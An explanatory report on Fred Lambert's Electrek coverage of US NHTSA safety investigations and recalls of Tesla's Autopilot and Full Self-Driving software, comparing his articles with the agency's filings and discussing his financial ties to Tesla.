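# Fred Lambert's reporting on US safety investigations and recalls of Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving

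## Lambert, Electrek and how a federal defect case works

Fred Lambert is a Canadian journalist and the editor-in-chief of Electrek, a news and commentary site about electric vehicles. He has written about Tesla there since 2015. His coverage includes the company's dealings with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US federal regulator of vehicle safety, over software that steers a Tesla and controls its speed while a human driver supervises. In 2021 NHTSA opened an investigation of crashes into emergency vehicles. Tesla recalled the software twice in 2023, and in 2024 the agency opened another investigation, of crashes in glare, fog and dust.

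Seth Weintraub owns Electrek and also publishes the technology sites 9to5Mac and 9to5Google. According to Inverse's *Electrek Editor Fred Lambert Is a Driving Force in Electric Transportation*, Weintraub noticed Lambert's posts in the Tesla section of Reddit and invited him to write. Lambert's pay at first came from clicks on the ads in his articles. Electrek describes him as the first journalist to try Tesla's Autopilot, in 2015, and credits him with many exclusive stories about the company's products.

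His articles on the regulator usually begin with a news report of a filing or announcement, often with long quotations, and end with his opinion under the heading "Electrek's Take", so readers can tell the regulator's position from his own. In *Tesla Autopilot is being investigated by NHTSA over 11 crashes*, from August 2021, he listed the crashes by date and place and quoted the agency's account of what it would examine. In his take, he wrote that he was not sure he understood the investigation, since Autopilot had trouble with any stationary object on a highway, not just emergency vehicles. The car site The Drive criticized these closing sections in its June 2018 article *The Dangerous Difference Between Electrek, Journalism, and Truth*, accusing him of using mild criticism there to pass as objective.

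### Lambert's interests and the dispute over his bias

Lambert bought Tesla shares after the company went public in 2010. Niedermeyer (2018) reported in *The Truth Behind Electrek’s Shady Alliance with Tesla* that Lambert and Weintraub both said in June 2018 that they no longer owned any. By May 2020 Lambert owned shares again, as well as three Tesla cars, according to his opinion piece for Electrek (2020). He sold all his shares in September 2024. Electrek discloses on its undated *About* page that some of its writers hold stock in Tesla and other green-energy companies, and that it earns money from affiliate links.

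The larger controversy concerned Tesla's referral program, which rewarded owners when new buyers used their personal codes. Lambert put a link to his code at the bottom of his articles. *Electrek’s Editor-in-Chief, Publisher Both Scoring $250,000 Tesla Roadsters for Free* (Cheromcha, 2018) reported that he had referred 69 buyers by October 2018. Fifty were enough for a free Roadster, a planned $250,000 sports car, and Weintraub had also passed that number. Three months later, in Electrek's *Tesla is giving away over 80 new Roadsters for free* (2019), Lambert disclosed that he had qualified for two of the cars and estimated that his referrals had brought Tesla about $15 million in sales. It is less clear what he has gained from the prize. Tesla's *Previous Referral Program* page states that the company later recalculated the Roadster discounts, and the car was still unreleased when Lambert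 sold his shares in 2024, according to Jalopnik's *Elon Musk's Antics Cause Tesla Superfan Journalist To Sell His Shares*.

Other motoring journalists saw a conflict of interest. The Truth About Cars' *Electrek Loonyland* (2017) was among the early attacks, and Niedermeyer made the fullest case the next year. He argued that favorable coverage earned Electrek leaks from inside Tesla and promotion by its chief executive, Elon Musk, and that the resulting traffic, the referral rewards and the share ownership were all incentives to keep the coverage favorable. He also objected that Electrek did not disclose these interests in every story. Lambert called the referral affair "a non-story". He said he took part as an owner and did not hide it, and that his critics' own outlets used affiliate links. Niedermeyer thought the comparison false, because an outlet's advertising department places such links,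 whereas Lambert collected the referral rewards personally.

Musk made the opposite charge in 2019, when Lambert criticized Tesla for closing stores and cutting employees' pay. He told Lambert publicly that he had become "de facto anti-Tesla". Lambert replied in his 2020 piece that about 6,000 of his 7,000 articles were about Tesla and that about 95 percent of those were positive. He described a fringe of fans who attacked anyone critical of the company, and argued that Musk was harming Tesla by relying on them for feedback. Business Insider (2020) treated the piece as a possible turning point.

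Lambert broke with Tesla four years later. In Electrek's *I sold all my Tesla shares (TSLA), here's why*, he wrote that Tesla had put artificial intelligence and robots ahead of its original mission of electric transport, that he no longer trusted Musk, and that he disagreed with the shareholders who had voted to restore Musk's pay package. He also expected a recession. He objected that Tesla measured its progress on self-driving by the distance between driver interventions but had never published the figures. Data collected by volunteers, which he called limited, showed 128 miles between critical interventions for the newest version of the software and 189 for an earlier one. By April 2025, Fortune (2025) was describing Electrek, in passing, as critical of Musk.

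By his own account, Lambert was a shareholder when NHTSA opened the 2021 investigation and when Tesla filed both 2023 recalls. The low-visibility investigation began in October 2024, the month after he sold his shares. His financial interest therefore favored Tesla in the first three cases, and he had published his distrust of Musk before the fourth. Whether a given article is right still depends on how it compares with the filings. Lambert says his policy is to be open about his biases rather than claim to have none.

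### Autopilot, FSD and Level 2

Tesla sells two driver-assistance products that news reports often confuse. Autopilot is mainly for highways. It combines Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane, with Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which adjusts speed to the vehicles ahead. Full Self-Driving (FSD) also works on city streets, where it makes turns and responds to traffic lights and stop signs. Tesla first released it to customers as FSD Beta and later renamed it FSD (Supervised).

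Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) differ in ability, but both are Level 2 systems on the driving automation scale maintained by the engineering body SAE International, which runs from 0 to 5. At Level 2 the software steers and controls speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout and correct any mistake at once. From Level 3 upward the software also watches the road, at least under certain conditions. The name "Full Self-Driving" suggests the upper end of the scale. Tesla's website has advertised that FSD "Drives for You", with a footnote saying that it requires active supervision and does not make the car autonomous.

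The shared responsibility complicates the search for a defect. When a Level 2 car hits something, the software has usually failed to respond and the driver has failed to step in. NHTSA therefore examines how the car detects hazards, how it keeps the driver attentive, and whether it warns the driver in time to act.

### From complaint to recall

NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation (ODI) handles defect cases. The DOT Office of Inspector General (2023), which audits the Department of Transportation, traces ODI's present process to a restructuring that began in 2016. NHTSA described that process publicly in *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020). At the time, ODI had just over 90 staff.

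ODI looks for possible defects in public complaints, of which it receives more than 6,000 a month, and in the data manufacturers must regularly send it on deaths, injuries, warranty claims and other signs of trouble. Its staff also read news reports, lawsuits and crash databases. They then rank possible defects by how often they occur, how badly they could hurt someone and whether a typical driver would notice them in time. In NHTSA's sample ranking, a potentially fatal fault reaches the top risk band at the second of five frequency levels if it gives little or no warning, but only at the fourth if it gives a good warning.

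Anyone may also petition NHTSA to open an investigation. *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Lambert, 2026) covered such a petition in October 2026. The petition concerned Tesla's Robotaxi ride service and a fleet that the agency put at about 1,000 vehicles.

If ODI finds enough evidence, it opens a **preliminary evaluation**, the first formal stage. It publishes a short statement of the suspected problem and sends the manufacturer an information request, a letter of numbered questions. In an undated slide presentation, NHTSA gives a target of four months for this stage. ODI may then close the case, or the manufacturer may file a recall. If ODI needs more testing or analysis, it upgrades the case to an **engineering analysis**, which has a target of twelve months. At this stage, investigators can commission vehicle tests, send crash specialists to the scene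 and question other manufacturers about comparable systems, although the rules allow some of these steps earlier. Either stage can take longer than its target. In the low-visibility case, the preliminary evaluation lasted more than fourteen months, from October 2024 until ODI upgraded the case in 2026.

An information request can be very broad. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a July 2, 2026 letter to Tesla in the low-visibility case, contains 24 requests, many with long lists of sub-questions. ODI asked for an inventory of every car that had ever had FSD active, crash videos, vehicle logs, tests and internal communications. It also quoted fifteen public statements by Tesla and Musk and asked whether each implied more automation than the system has. For every relevant software change, Tesla had to state whether it intended to file a recall and, if not, why not.

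The deadline was August 12, just under six weeks away. A company that needs longer must ask for an extension at least five business days beforehand and still submit whatever it has on the original date. It may withhold legally privileged documents if it lists them, and it may claim confidentiality for business information, in which case the public sees only a redacted version. A company that doesn't answer fully and on time can face a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a ceiling of $139,356,994 for a related series of violations. NHTSA can also go to court. The penalties apply whether or not the software turns out to be defective.

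Most cases that end in a recall never reach a formal ruling. When there is enough evidence of a safety defect and the company has not acted, ODI may convene a panel of NHTSA experts and then send a letter requesting a recall. If the company still refuses, the decision passes to the Secretary of Transportation, whose powers NHTSA exercises in practice. Under the U.S. Code's *Notification of defects and noncompliance*, the Secretary makes an initial decision that a defect exists, publishes it and gives the company a chance to contest it. The Secretary can order the company to notify owners and provide a remedy only after making a final decision. The Department of Justice can ask a federal court to enforce a recall.

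A recall is "voluntary" if the company files before the government orders it to, but the law still requires it to file. A manufacturer must notify NHTSA and owners once it learns of a defect and decides in good faith that the defect relates to safety, meaning that it creates an unreasonable risk of a crash, or of death or injury in one. NHTSA applies a stricter test to the timing and requires the report within five working days of when the company knew, or should have known, of the defect. If the company acts at the agency's urging, during or after an investigation, NHTSA internally classifies the recall as an "influenced recall", but the duties that follow are the same. In 2019 the agency oversaw 966 recalls and needed only 88 formal investigations.

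The law requires a free remedy, and for a software defect this can be an over-the-air update, which the manufacturer sends to the car wirelessly, without a workshop visit. The manufacturer must still notify owners within 60 days of the filing. Under a 2021 amendment, it then reports every quarter for two years how many vehicles have had the remedy. A wireless update can reach nearly the whole fleet within weeks, but that count does not show whether the new software works. ODI can examine that by opening a **recall query**, an investigation of whether the company gave owners proper notice and an adequate remedy. It opened one after the December 2023 Autopilot recall.

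### The Standing General Order

Since June 2021, NHTSA has also collected evidence through its Standing General Order, which requires manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes on public roads in which a driver-assistance or automated-driving system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. For Level 2 systems, a crash qualifies if it kills someone, sends someone to hospital, involves a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, or sets off an airbag. At first the order also covered Level 2 crashes that only left a car needing a tow, and companies had one day to report the most serious cases. In June 2025, NHTSA dropped the towing criterion and extended the deadline to five days.

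The resulting totals are useful for finding crashes to investigate, but they do not measure how dangerous a system is. That requires a crash rate, such as crashes per mile driven with the system on. If a company's customers drive twice as many miles and have twice as many crashes, the total doubles but the rate stays the same. Lambert made a similar point in 2021, when he suggested that the growing number of Teslas on the road might explain the recent rise in emergency-vehicle crashes. Totals are also hard to compare between companies. Tesla's cars transmit data after many crashes, while a manufacturer whose cars do not may learn of a crash only if someone complains, and so may report fewer of them. Tesla has also filed some reports late and kept much of their content from the public.

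ODI's July 2026 letter to Tesla reflects both limits. ODI asked for monthly mileage since July 2024, broken down by FSD, Autopilot and manual driving. Those figures are needed to calculate crash rates, and the crash reports don't include them. ODI was also investigating nine crashes but could list Standing General Order numbers for only seven.

In NHTSA's case numbers, PE stands for a preliminary evaluation, EA for an engineering analysis and V for a vehicle recall. The vehicle counts for the two investigations below are from when each one opened. The count for the low-visibility case comes from Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), a Chinese wire story.

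| Date | Case | Number | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | Autopilot and emergency vehicles, investigation | PE21020, later EA22002 | about 765,000 |
| February 2023 | FSD Beta, recall | 23V085 | 362,758 |
| December 2023 | Autopilot, recall | 23V838 | 2,031,220 |
| October 2024 | FSD in low visibility, investigation | PE24031, later EA26002 | about 2.4 million |

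## Driver attention: the emergency-vehicle probe and the December 2023 Autopilot recall

On August 13, 2021, ODI opened preliminary evaluation PE21-020 into Teslas that had hit vehicles at emergency scenes. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2021) lists eleven such crashes since January 2018, with 17 injuries and one death, and estimates that the investigation covers 765,000 cars. Most of the crashes happened after dark, at scenes with warnings such as flashing lights, flares, cones or an illuminated arrow board. ODI confirmed that either Autopilot or its cruise control was on as each car approached. ODI planned to study how Autopilot detects hazards, where it works, and how it keeps drivers attentive.

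The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but can only recommend changes, had already asked for better monitoring of Tesla drivers and limits on where Autopilot could operate. Krisher (2021) reported in *Tesla Autopilot hit with probe for crashing into first-responder vehicles* that NHTSA had not acted on any of the recommendations.

Lambert's article appeared on August 16, the same day as Krisher's, but left out the injuries, the death and the number of cars, which Krisher included. Readers could tell from Lambert's list how often the crashes had happened, but not how serious they were.

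Lambert also argued that inattentive drivers were "a problem with any cruise control system". He suggested that NHTSA might be asking whether Autopilot makes drivers complacent, but did not see what that had to do with emergency vehicles.

### Hands on the wheel, eyes elsewhere

Crashes at emergency scenes were useful evidence of driver complacency because such scenes are hard to miss. On June 8, 2022, ODI upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA22-002, which covered about 830,000 cars. ODI dropped one of the original eleven crashes, in which the struck vehicle was out of traffic with no lights on, and added six others, some involving road-maintenance trucks, for a total of sixteen.

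NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) reports that in the crashes with video, the scene would have been visible for an average of eight seconds before impact. At 65 miles per hour, a car travels about 760 feet in that time. In all eleven crashes with more detailed data, the car registered the driver's hands on the wheel, yet no driver took evasive action between two and five seconds before impact. Nine of the eleven cars gave no attention alert until the last minute before impact, and four of those gave none at all during the stretch of Autopilot use that ended in the crash. On average, Autopilot gave up control less than a second before the collision.

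These drivers apparently did what the monitoring system required but did not watch the road. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated vehicles, told Krisher (2022) that the position of a driver's hands reveals little about the driver's attention (*An investigation into 16 Tesla ‘Autopilot’ car crashes just got more serious*). General Motors' Super Cruise instead used infrared cameras to check that the driver was looking ahead. Smith cautioned that even a driver who looks ahead may not take in the road.

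ODI also reviewed a broader set of 191 crashes and set aside 85 because of outside factors or poor data. In about half of the remaining 106, the main problem was that the driver did not intervene or intervened ineffectively. In about a quarter, the main problem was that the driver used Autopilot in conditions Tesla's manual warned about, such as rain, snow, ice or roads other than limited-access highways.

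The engineering analysis would therefore examine whether Autopilot weakened the driver's supervision. This was essentially the question about complacency that Lambert had raised and set aside ten months earlier. NHTSA added that a driver's misuse does not rule out a defect, particularly when the design makes the misuse foreseeable.

### Lambert's doubts against the final analysis

By the time ODI finished, emergency scenes were a small part of the case. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the closing document, covers 956 crashes reported up to August 30, 2023, in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. ODI excluded 489 because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off, or the crash was otherwise unrelated to the case. It sorted the other 467 into three groups.

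| Crash type | What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Frontal collision | The Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path | 211 |
| Loss of traction | The car left the road in low-grip conditions, such as on wet pavement | 145 |
| Accidental override | The driver's steering switched off Autosteer but left cruise control on, and the car left its lane | 111 |

The frontal collisions included the emergency-vehicle crashes and accounted for 13 fatal crashes, with 14 deaths and 49 injuries. Lambert was right that Autopilot had difficulty with more than emergency vehicles, but that was a reason to widen the investigation, and ODI had said from the start that it would look at similar crashes.

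His comparison with ordinary cruise control is harder to judge. The crash data do show inattention. In NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), investigators estimated how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver before each of 109 frontal collisions. It was at least five seconds in 59 of them, including 19 where it was at least ten. In 82 percent of the 135 incidents where investigators could identify the driver's response, the driver braked less than a second before the crash or not at all. In a fatal crash they reviewed from Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023, a Model Y at highway speed hit the side of a tractor-trailer turning across its path. ODI concluded that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid it.

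ODI questioned twelve other manufacturers, tested some of their Level 2 systems, and called Tesla an "industry outlier". This counts against Lambert's view that the problem was not special to Tesla, although inattention alone would fit that view. Autopilot combined weak checks on the driver with a lot of control over the car. It resisted manual steering, and a driver who steered anyway switched Autosteer off. The rival systems that ODI tested paused while the driver steered and then resumed, which makes it easier for a driver to stay involved. ODI also criticized the name "Autopilot" for encouraging too much trust, while competitors preferred words such as "assist".

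This is good evidence that Tesla's design differed from its competitors' in ways that could encourage inattention. It doesn't directly address Lambert's argument, because ODI compared Autopilot with other Level 2 systems, not with ordinary cruise control. ODI also didn't publish crash rates that would show how much the design difference mattered.

It is also unclear whether a larger fleet explained the rise in crashes. Of the sixteen crashes listed, one occurred in 2018, two in 2019, four in 2020, eight in 2021 and one in January 2022. Some of that increase may reflect better reporting, since ODI learned of two of the 2021 crashes only from Tesla's reply to an information request. Crash rates might settle the question, but ODI found that gaps in Tesla's data left them uncertain. Tesla mostly received automatic reports of crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and only 18 percent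 of police-reported crashes set off airbags. Lambert's explanation may be correct, but it would not have cleared Autopilot, because ODI based its finding on how avoidable the individual crashes were.

### What the December 2023 recall changed

While the analysis was under way, NHTSA also looked into a setting, called "Elon mode", that removed the prompts to drivers. NHTSA wrote to Tesla that relaxing these controls could make drivers less attentive, and ordered it to answer questions by August 25, 2023. Lambert thought the order meant that regulators wanted Tesla to do all it could to stop drivers from evading the prompts, although he thought it could not stop every driver.

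NHTSA presented its tentative conclusions on Autopilot to Tesla in meetings that began on October 16. Tesla decided on a recall on December 5 and filed it a week later. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) covers 2,031,220 vehicles, some built as early as 2012. According to Tesla, the defect was that the "prominence and scope" of Autosteer's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. A driver might not be ready to intervene, might not notice that Autosteer had switched off, or might not realize that it couldn't handle the conditions.

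AARP's *Tesla Recalls More Than 2 Million Vehicles to Correct Autosteer Problems* cites a letter in which NHTSA told Tesla that it had focused on 322 of the 956 crashes. That equals the 211 frontal collisions plus the 111 accidental overrides, so it appears to exclude the loss-of-traction crashes.

NHTSA later set out the over-the-air update in detail in NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024). It had five parts:

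- Owners could choose to start Autopilot with a single pull of the stalk. With this option on, a driver who accidentally overrode Autosteer also switched off cruise control, and the car slowed enough for the driver to notice.
- The software applied stricter attention requirements off the highway when the car approached traffic controls, such as stop signs.
- It monitored the driver more closely just after Autopilot came on.
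- It suspended Autopilot for a week after it had forced a driver off the system three or five times, depending on whether the car had a usable cabin camera.
- In the Model 3 and Model Y, attention alerts appeared in larger type and higher on the screen.

Tesla did not accept NHTSA's analysis. It wrote that it was filing "in the interest of resolving" the investigation, but estimated in the same report that 100 percent of the recalled cars had the defect. Tesla's recall page, *Update Vehicle Firmware to Prevent Driver Misuse of Autosteer*, told owners that their cars were safe to drive and that the update would not disable Autosteer. Cars with a cabin camera and newer computers received the update first.

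In Electrek's *Tesla adds more alerts to Autopilot as part of NHTSA ‘safety recall’* (2023), Lambert quoted Tesla's disagreement and its description of the remedy at length. He called the outcome "not a bad resolution" for Tesla, which only had to send out another cheap update, but "a bit of a bummer" for owners who used Autopilot properly and would now face more "nag", as owners call the alerts. He mentioned the original eleven crashes, but not the 956 that NHTSA had since reviewed or any deaths. He therefore judged the recall mainly by its cost to Tesla and its annoyance to drivers, and hardly considered whether it would prevent crashes.

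One of Lambert's complaints bears on safety. He noted that the alerts could be hard to clear even with his hands on the wheel, because the car registered his hands only if he applied enough pressure. Together with the 2022 findings, this suggests that the check could bother attentive drivers and still fail to catch inattentive ones.

The recall also did not address the weakness Lambert had identified in 2021, Autopilot's trouble with spotting and stopping for obstacles. All five changes concerned the driver's behavior or understanding of the system. Safety experts told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) that the update was a good step but did not fix the obstacle problem.

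Lambert wrongly reported that the recall concluded the investigation. Bloomberg News' *Tesla recalls 2 million cars to fix autopilot safety flaws* (2023) stated that NHTSA would keep it open while monitoring the fix. The agency closed it more than four months later, on April 25, 2024. When it did, NHTSA described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do, and blamed that gap for foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes.

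### The recall query

The same day, ODI opened a recall query, RQ24009, to check whether the remedy worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) records 20 crashes of cars that already had the update, with no reported injuries. Nine were frontal collisions, six involved a loss of traction and five followed an accidental override, so all the earlier crash types had recurred. That total does not show whether the update reduced the risk. ODI asked Tesla for weekly Autopilot mileage with and without the remedy.

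The design of the remedy raised more immediate doubts. On cars already on the road, the single-pull option was off by default. Owners had to turn it on in a menu, and drivers could turn it off again, even while driving. NHTSA also tested updated cars with the cabin camera obscured and found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. ODI also wanted to know why Tesla had released updates to reduce crashes on wet roads and in high-speed turn lanes without including them in the recall.

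Fortune (2024) reported that the camera test found no difference between the warnings before and after the recall, but NHTSA's letter mentions that result only for cars with an obscured camera. The article also quoted Phil Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University professor who studies automated driving safety, as saying that Tesla had tried to do "the least possible remedy".

Lambert had reached a milder version of this view a few days before NHTSA sent its letter. In Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot is again under NHTSA investigation after doubts over recall remedy* (2024), he wrote that the recall "always felt like a compromise", since Tesla disputed the findings and the update mostly increased alerts slightly. He guessed that the part requiring owners to opt in was monitoring through the cabin camera, but the letter later showed that it was the single-pull option.

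He also called the camera monitoring "fairly strong now", because it alerted drivers who looked away for more than three seconds. But he added that NHTSA might be investigating a widely known way around it, which he did not want to publicize. That guess seems reasonable, since NHTSA ran a test with an obscured camera.

By January 2026, 2,007,492 of the recalled cars, or 98.8 percent, had received the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). NHTSA does not appear to have closed the recall query by late 2026, although the query's current status is uncertain, so it is still unclear whether the agency considers the remedy adequate.

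### Sleeping drivers in 2026

An NBC News investigation found 43 videos of people who appeared to be asleep in the driver's seat of moving Teslas, 17 of them posted in 2026. On September 9 of that year, Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, wrote to Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy and requested answers by September 30. According to his office's *Krishnamoorthi Demands NHTSA Action After Tesla Drivers Caught Sleeping Behind the Wheel* (2026), he asked how well the camera worked when a driver covered it or wore sunglasses, and what findings would lead NHTSA to seek a recall. He also objected to Tesla's on-screen message "Drowsiness detected. Stay focused with FSD", arguing that a drowsy driver is less able to provide the supervision that FSD requires.

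Lambert agreed with him. In *Congressman presses DOT on Tesla FSD after 43 sleeping-driver videos*, published by Electrek on September 10, he described drivers who defeated the camera with sunglasses or a folded banknote. He wrote that Tesla had designed its monitoring "around keeping the feature on", when the system should have made a drowsy driver take the wheel or pulled the car over. He called the sleeping drivers an example of "the behavior Tesla's design invites". In 2021 he had treated inattention as a problem with any cruise control, but his position was now close to NHTSA's 2024 finding that Autopilot's design led to foreseeable misuse.

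Lambert expected little from the letter because he thought the Department of Transportation had failed to act on most Tesla safety questions. He still presented the low-visibility investigation, EA26002, as the relevant case and wrote that NHTSA was "already one step from a recall". That investigation mainly concerns whether FSD detects poor camera visibility and warns the driver in time. A recall on those grounds might not help if a driver falls asleep in clear weather.

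He did not mention the recall query, or NHTSA's earlier conclusion that Autopilot did not keep drivers attentive enough, which Krishnamoorthi had cited. Those are closer precedents, but in its 2024 letter to Tesla about the query, ODI defined the system under review as Autopilot and expressly excluded FSD. So neither investigation is directly about drivers who fall asleep while using FSD.

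## Traffic rules: the February 2023 FSD Beta recall

Ten months before the Autopilot recall, Tesla recalled FSD Beta because the software could break traffic rules. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023), filed on February 15, covers 362,758 cars that had FSD Beta or were about to receive it. Tesla estimated that every one of them had the defect. It listed four situations in which the software might break the law before some drivers stepped in:

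- driving through an intersection on a "stale" yellow light, one that has been yellow for some time
- stopping too briefly at a stop sign, particularly when nobody else was at the intersection
- adjusting speed where the limit changed, including when the driver had set the car to exceed the limit
- leaving a turn-only lane to continue straight ahead

NHTSA raised these concerns on January 25, 2023, and asked Tesla to file a recall. They then met several times, in part to discuss Tesla's proposed over-the-air update. On February 7, Tesla agreed to what it called a voluntary recall, "while not concurring with the agency's analysis". It had found 18 possibly related warranty claims from May 2019 to September 2022 and knew of no related injuries or deaths.

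*Tesla recalls all 362,758 vehicles with Full Self-Driving Beta* (Krisher, 2023) reports that NHTSA found the faults while testing cars for its wider investigation of Tesla's software. The agency concluded that FSD Beta created an unreasonable safety risk because it did not follow traffic laws well enough.

A smaller recall in February 2022 had set a precedent. Tesla had programmed the software to roll through stop signs at low speed, which NHTSA also treated as a safety defect. Only about 60,000 cars had FSD Beta at the time, according to *The tech CEO behind the Super Bowl ad warning against self-driving tech* (Hetzner, 2023).

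### Lambert's article and the word "recall"

In Electrek's *Tesla is forced to ‘recall’ all Full Self-Driving Beta with update*, Lambert put "recall" in quotation marks in the headline and the text. He wrote that the four faults were well-known, frequent mistakes that Tesla's regular updates had never fully fixed. Since Tesla was already working on all four, he suspected that the remedy was "just the usual next Tesla FSD Beta update". He still thought the case was important because it showed that NHTSA was watching FSD Beta closely and was willing to pressure Tesla.

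Tesla, by contrast, wrote that the faults occurred only in "certain rare circumstances". Neither Tesla nor Lambert said how often they occurred. The 18 warranty claims are a poor measure of this, since a driver who corrects a bad maneuver has little reason to file one. Lambert did not mention NHTSA's tests, although they would have supported his point about how closely the agency was watching.

Musk wrote that calling a wireless update a recall was "anachronistic and just flat wrong", and he had argued in September 2022 that NHTSA should stop classifying such updates as recalls. The word does suggest that owners must take their cars to a workshop, which none of these owners had to do. Lambert counted Musk's objection among "the usual concerns" without saying whether he agreed. He put "recall" in quotation marks, and did so again for the Autopilot recall in December 2023.

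A recall legally depends on the defect, whatever form the repair takes, which answers Musk's objection. Tesla told owners in its letter, *Important Safety Recall*, that it had decided a safety defect existed. That decision triggers all the usual duties of a recall. Hetzner added that a company cannot patch the software on its own terms, because the fix has to satisfy the regulator.

Musk has a reasonable point about ordinary language, but a new name would leave those duties in place. If NHTSA instead exempted updates from the recall process, Tesla could fix a dangerous fault without telling owners it had existed.

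### Was the remedy just the next update?

Lambert was largely right about the timing and packaging of the remedy. Tesla's recall page, *Update Vehicle Firmware to Improve Certain FSD Beta Driving Operations*, identified the fix as FSD Beta 11.3.1, which the company began sending to cars on March 6, 2023. Employees had already been using version 11.3 for several weeks, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla releases FSD Beta 11.3.1 to employees to address OTA recall*. autoevolution described the change from 11.3 to 11.3.1 as small. The next version, 11.3.2, also merged FSD Beta with Autopilot's software and made several other changes, according to CleanTechnica's *Tesla Updates FSD In Response To NHTSA Recall Notice* (2023).

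The recall still had effects that a routine update would not have had. Tesla stopped giving FSD Beta to new buyers and subscribers until the fix was ready. Tesla's *Recall Remedy Description from Vehicle Software Release Notes for 2022.45.10* describes a change for each fault and states that all later versions of FSD Beta will keep the remedy. It is unclear how many of these changes were already in version 11.3 before NHTSA asked for a recall.

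| Fault | What Tesla changed |
|---|---|
| Yellow lights | The software weighs how hard the car must brake to stop, how long it needs to clear the intersection, and how far across it will be when the light turns red |
| Stop signs | The car slows down more noticeably on the approach |
| Speed limits | The car responds earlier to speed-limit signs. The display glows if the set speed is more than 50 percent over the limit. Drivers can set a margin above the limit only as a percentage, no longer as a fixed amount |
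| Turn-only lanes | The car uses its turn signal when it leaves the lane to go straight |

Some of the changes were modest. A car could still go straight from a turn lane as long as it signaled. Tesla changed how the car slowed down at stop signs, although its filing had described the problem as how long the car stayed stopped. In a 40 mph zone, the new speed warning would appear only when the set speed was above 60 mph.

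Raj Rajkumar, a professor of computer engineering at Carnegie Mellon University, doubted that any update could fix all the faults. He told Krisher that cameras miss a lot and that Tesla would have solved these problems long ago if it could. He also questioned whether NHTSA would require tests of the update before it was released. The agency replied only that it works closely with manufacturers to make sure remedies are adequate.

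### Red lights and oncoming lanes

On October 7, 2025, ODI opened an investigation, PE25012, into traffic violations by cars using FSD. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) covers about 2.88 million cars and 58 incidents, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. ODI knew of no deaths.

Many of the reports concerned red lights. ODI had 18 complaints and one media report of cars that failed to stop fully, moved off before the light changed, or misread the signal. It also had reports of six crashes, four with injuries, in which a Tesla entered an intersection against a red light. At least some of the cars had first stopped completely. Several incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested the fault was repeatable. NHTSA understood that Tesla had since addressed the problem there.

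A similar number of reports described cars on the wrong side of the road. They came from 18 complaints, two crash reports and two media reports. Some cars entered opposing lanes during or after a turn, some crossed double yellow lines, and others tried to turn the wrong way onto a road despite warning signs.

Only one of the four faults from 2023 clearly reappears in these reports. ODI cited four crash reports, six complaints and one media report of cars that went straight from a turn-only lane or turned from a through lane. This suggests that the 2023 remedy did not fully work, although ODI did not date the incidents and some may have happened before the update. Running a red light is related to the old problem with late yellow lights but is more dangerous, because cross traffic may already be moving. Driving into opposing lanes was not among the 2023 faults. ODI did not name stop-sign or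 speed-limit violations, but it did not rule out considering other violations.

*A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026) describes a Model 3 that failed to stop at a New Jersey intersection in July 2025 and killed the 82-year-old driver of another car. Tesla had told NHTSA it had verified that driver assistance was on. Lambert did not establish whether the system was FSD or Autopilot, so the crash cannot show that FSD still had the stop-sign fault.

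The 2025 investigation also differs from the Autopilot cases because ODI is asking whether even an attentive driver gets enough warning when FSD makes an unexpected move. A driver who has watched the car stop at a red light, for example, may not expect it to set off again before the light turns green. In many of the Autopilot crashes, an attentive driver would have had time to react.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), a letter to Tesla dated December 3, cites 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and four media reports, 80 in all. ODI now explicitly included violations at railroad crossings. For each crash, it asked for a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation and for Tesla's view on whether an attentive driver could have intervened. It also asked for monthly mileage with FSD on and off.

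### Tesla's extensions and Lambert's criticism

Tesla's answers were due on January 19, 2026. The first of four NHTSA notices titled *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) gave Tesla more time to answer ten of the eleven questions. Tesla had written that it still had 8,313 records to check by hand and could process about 300 a day. It was also answering two other information requests from NHTSA, and argued that three at once were "unduly burdensome".

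| Extension granted | Material | New deadline |
|---|---|---|
| January 15 | Ten of the eleven questions | February 23 |
| February 20 | Crash data and video files | March 9 |
| March 4 | Tesla's tests and software changes | April 13 |
| March 20 | Accounts of individual crashes | April 17 |

Lambert covered the second extension in Electrek's *Tesla is having a hard time turning over its FSD traffic violation* (2026). He argued that a company with billions of miles of driving data should not need months to retrieve files on known incidents. He was also troubled that Tesla was expanding its driverless Robotaxi service with the same software. He wanted NHTSA to be "more aggressive" about deadlines, but expected the courts, rather than regulators, to put pressure on Tesla. Three years earlier, he had taken the FSD Beta recall as a sign that NHTSA was willing to pressure the company.

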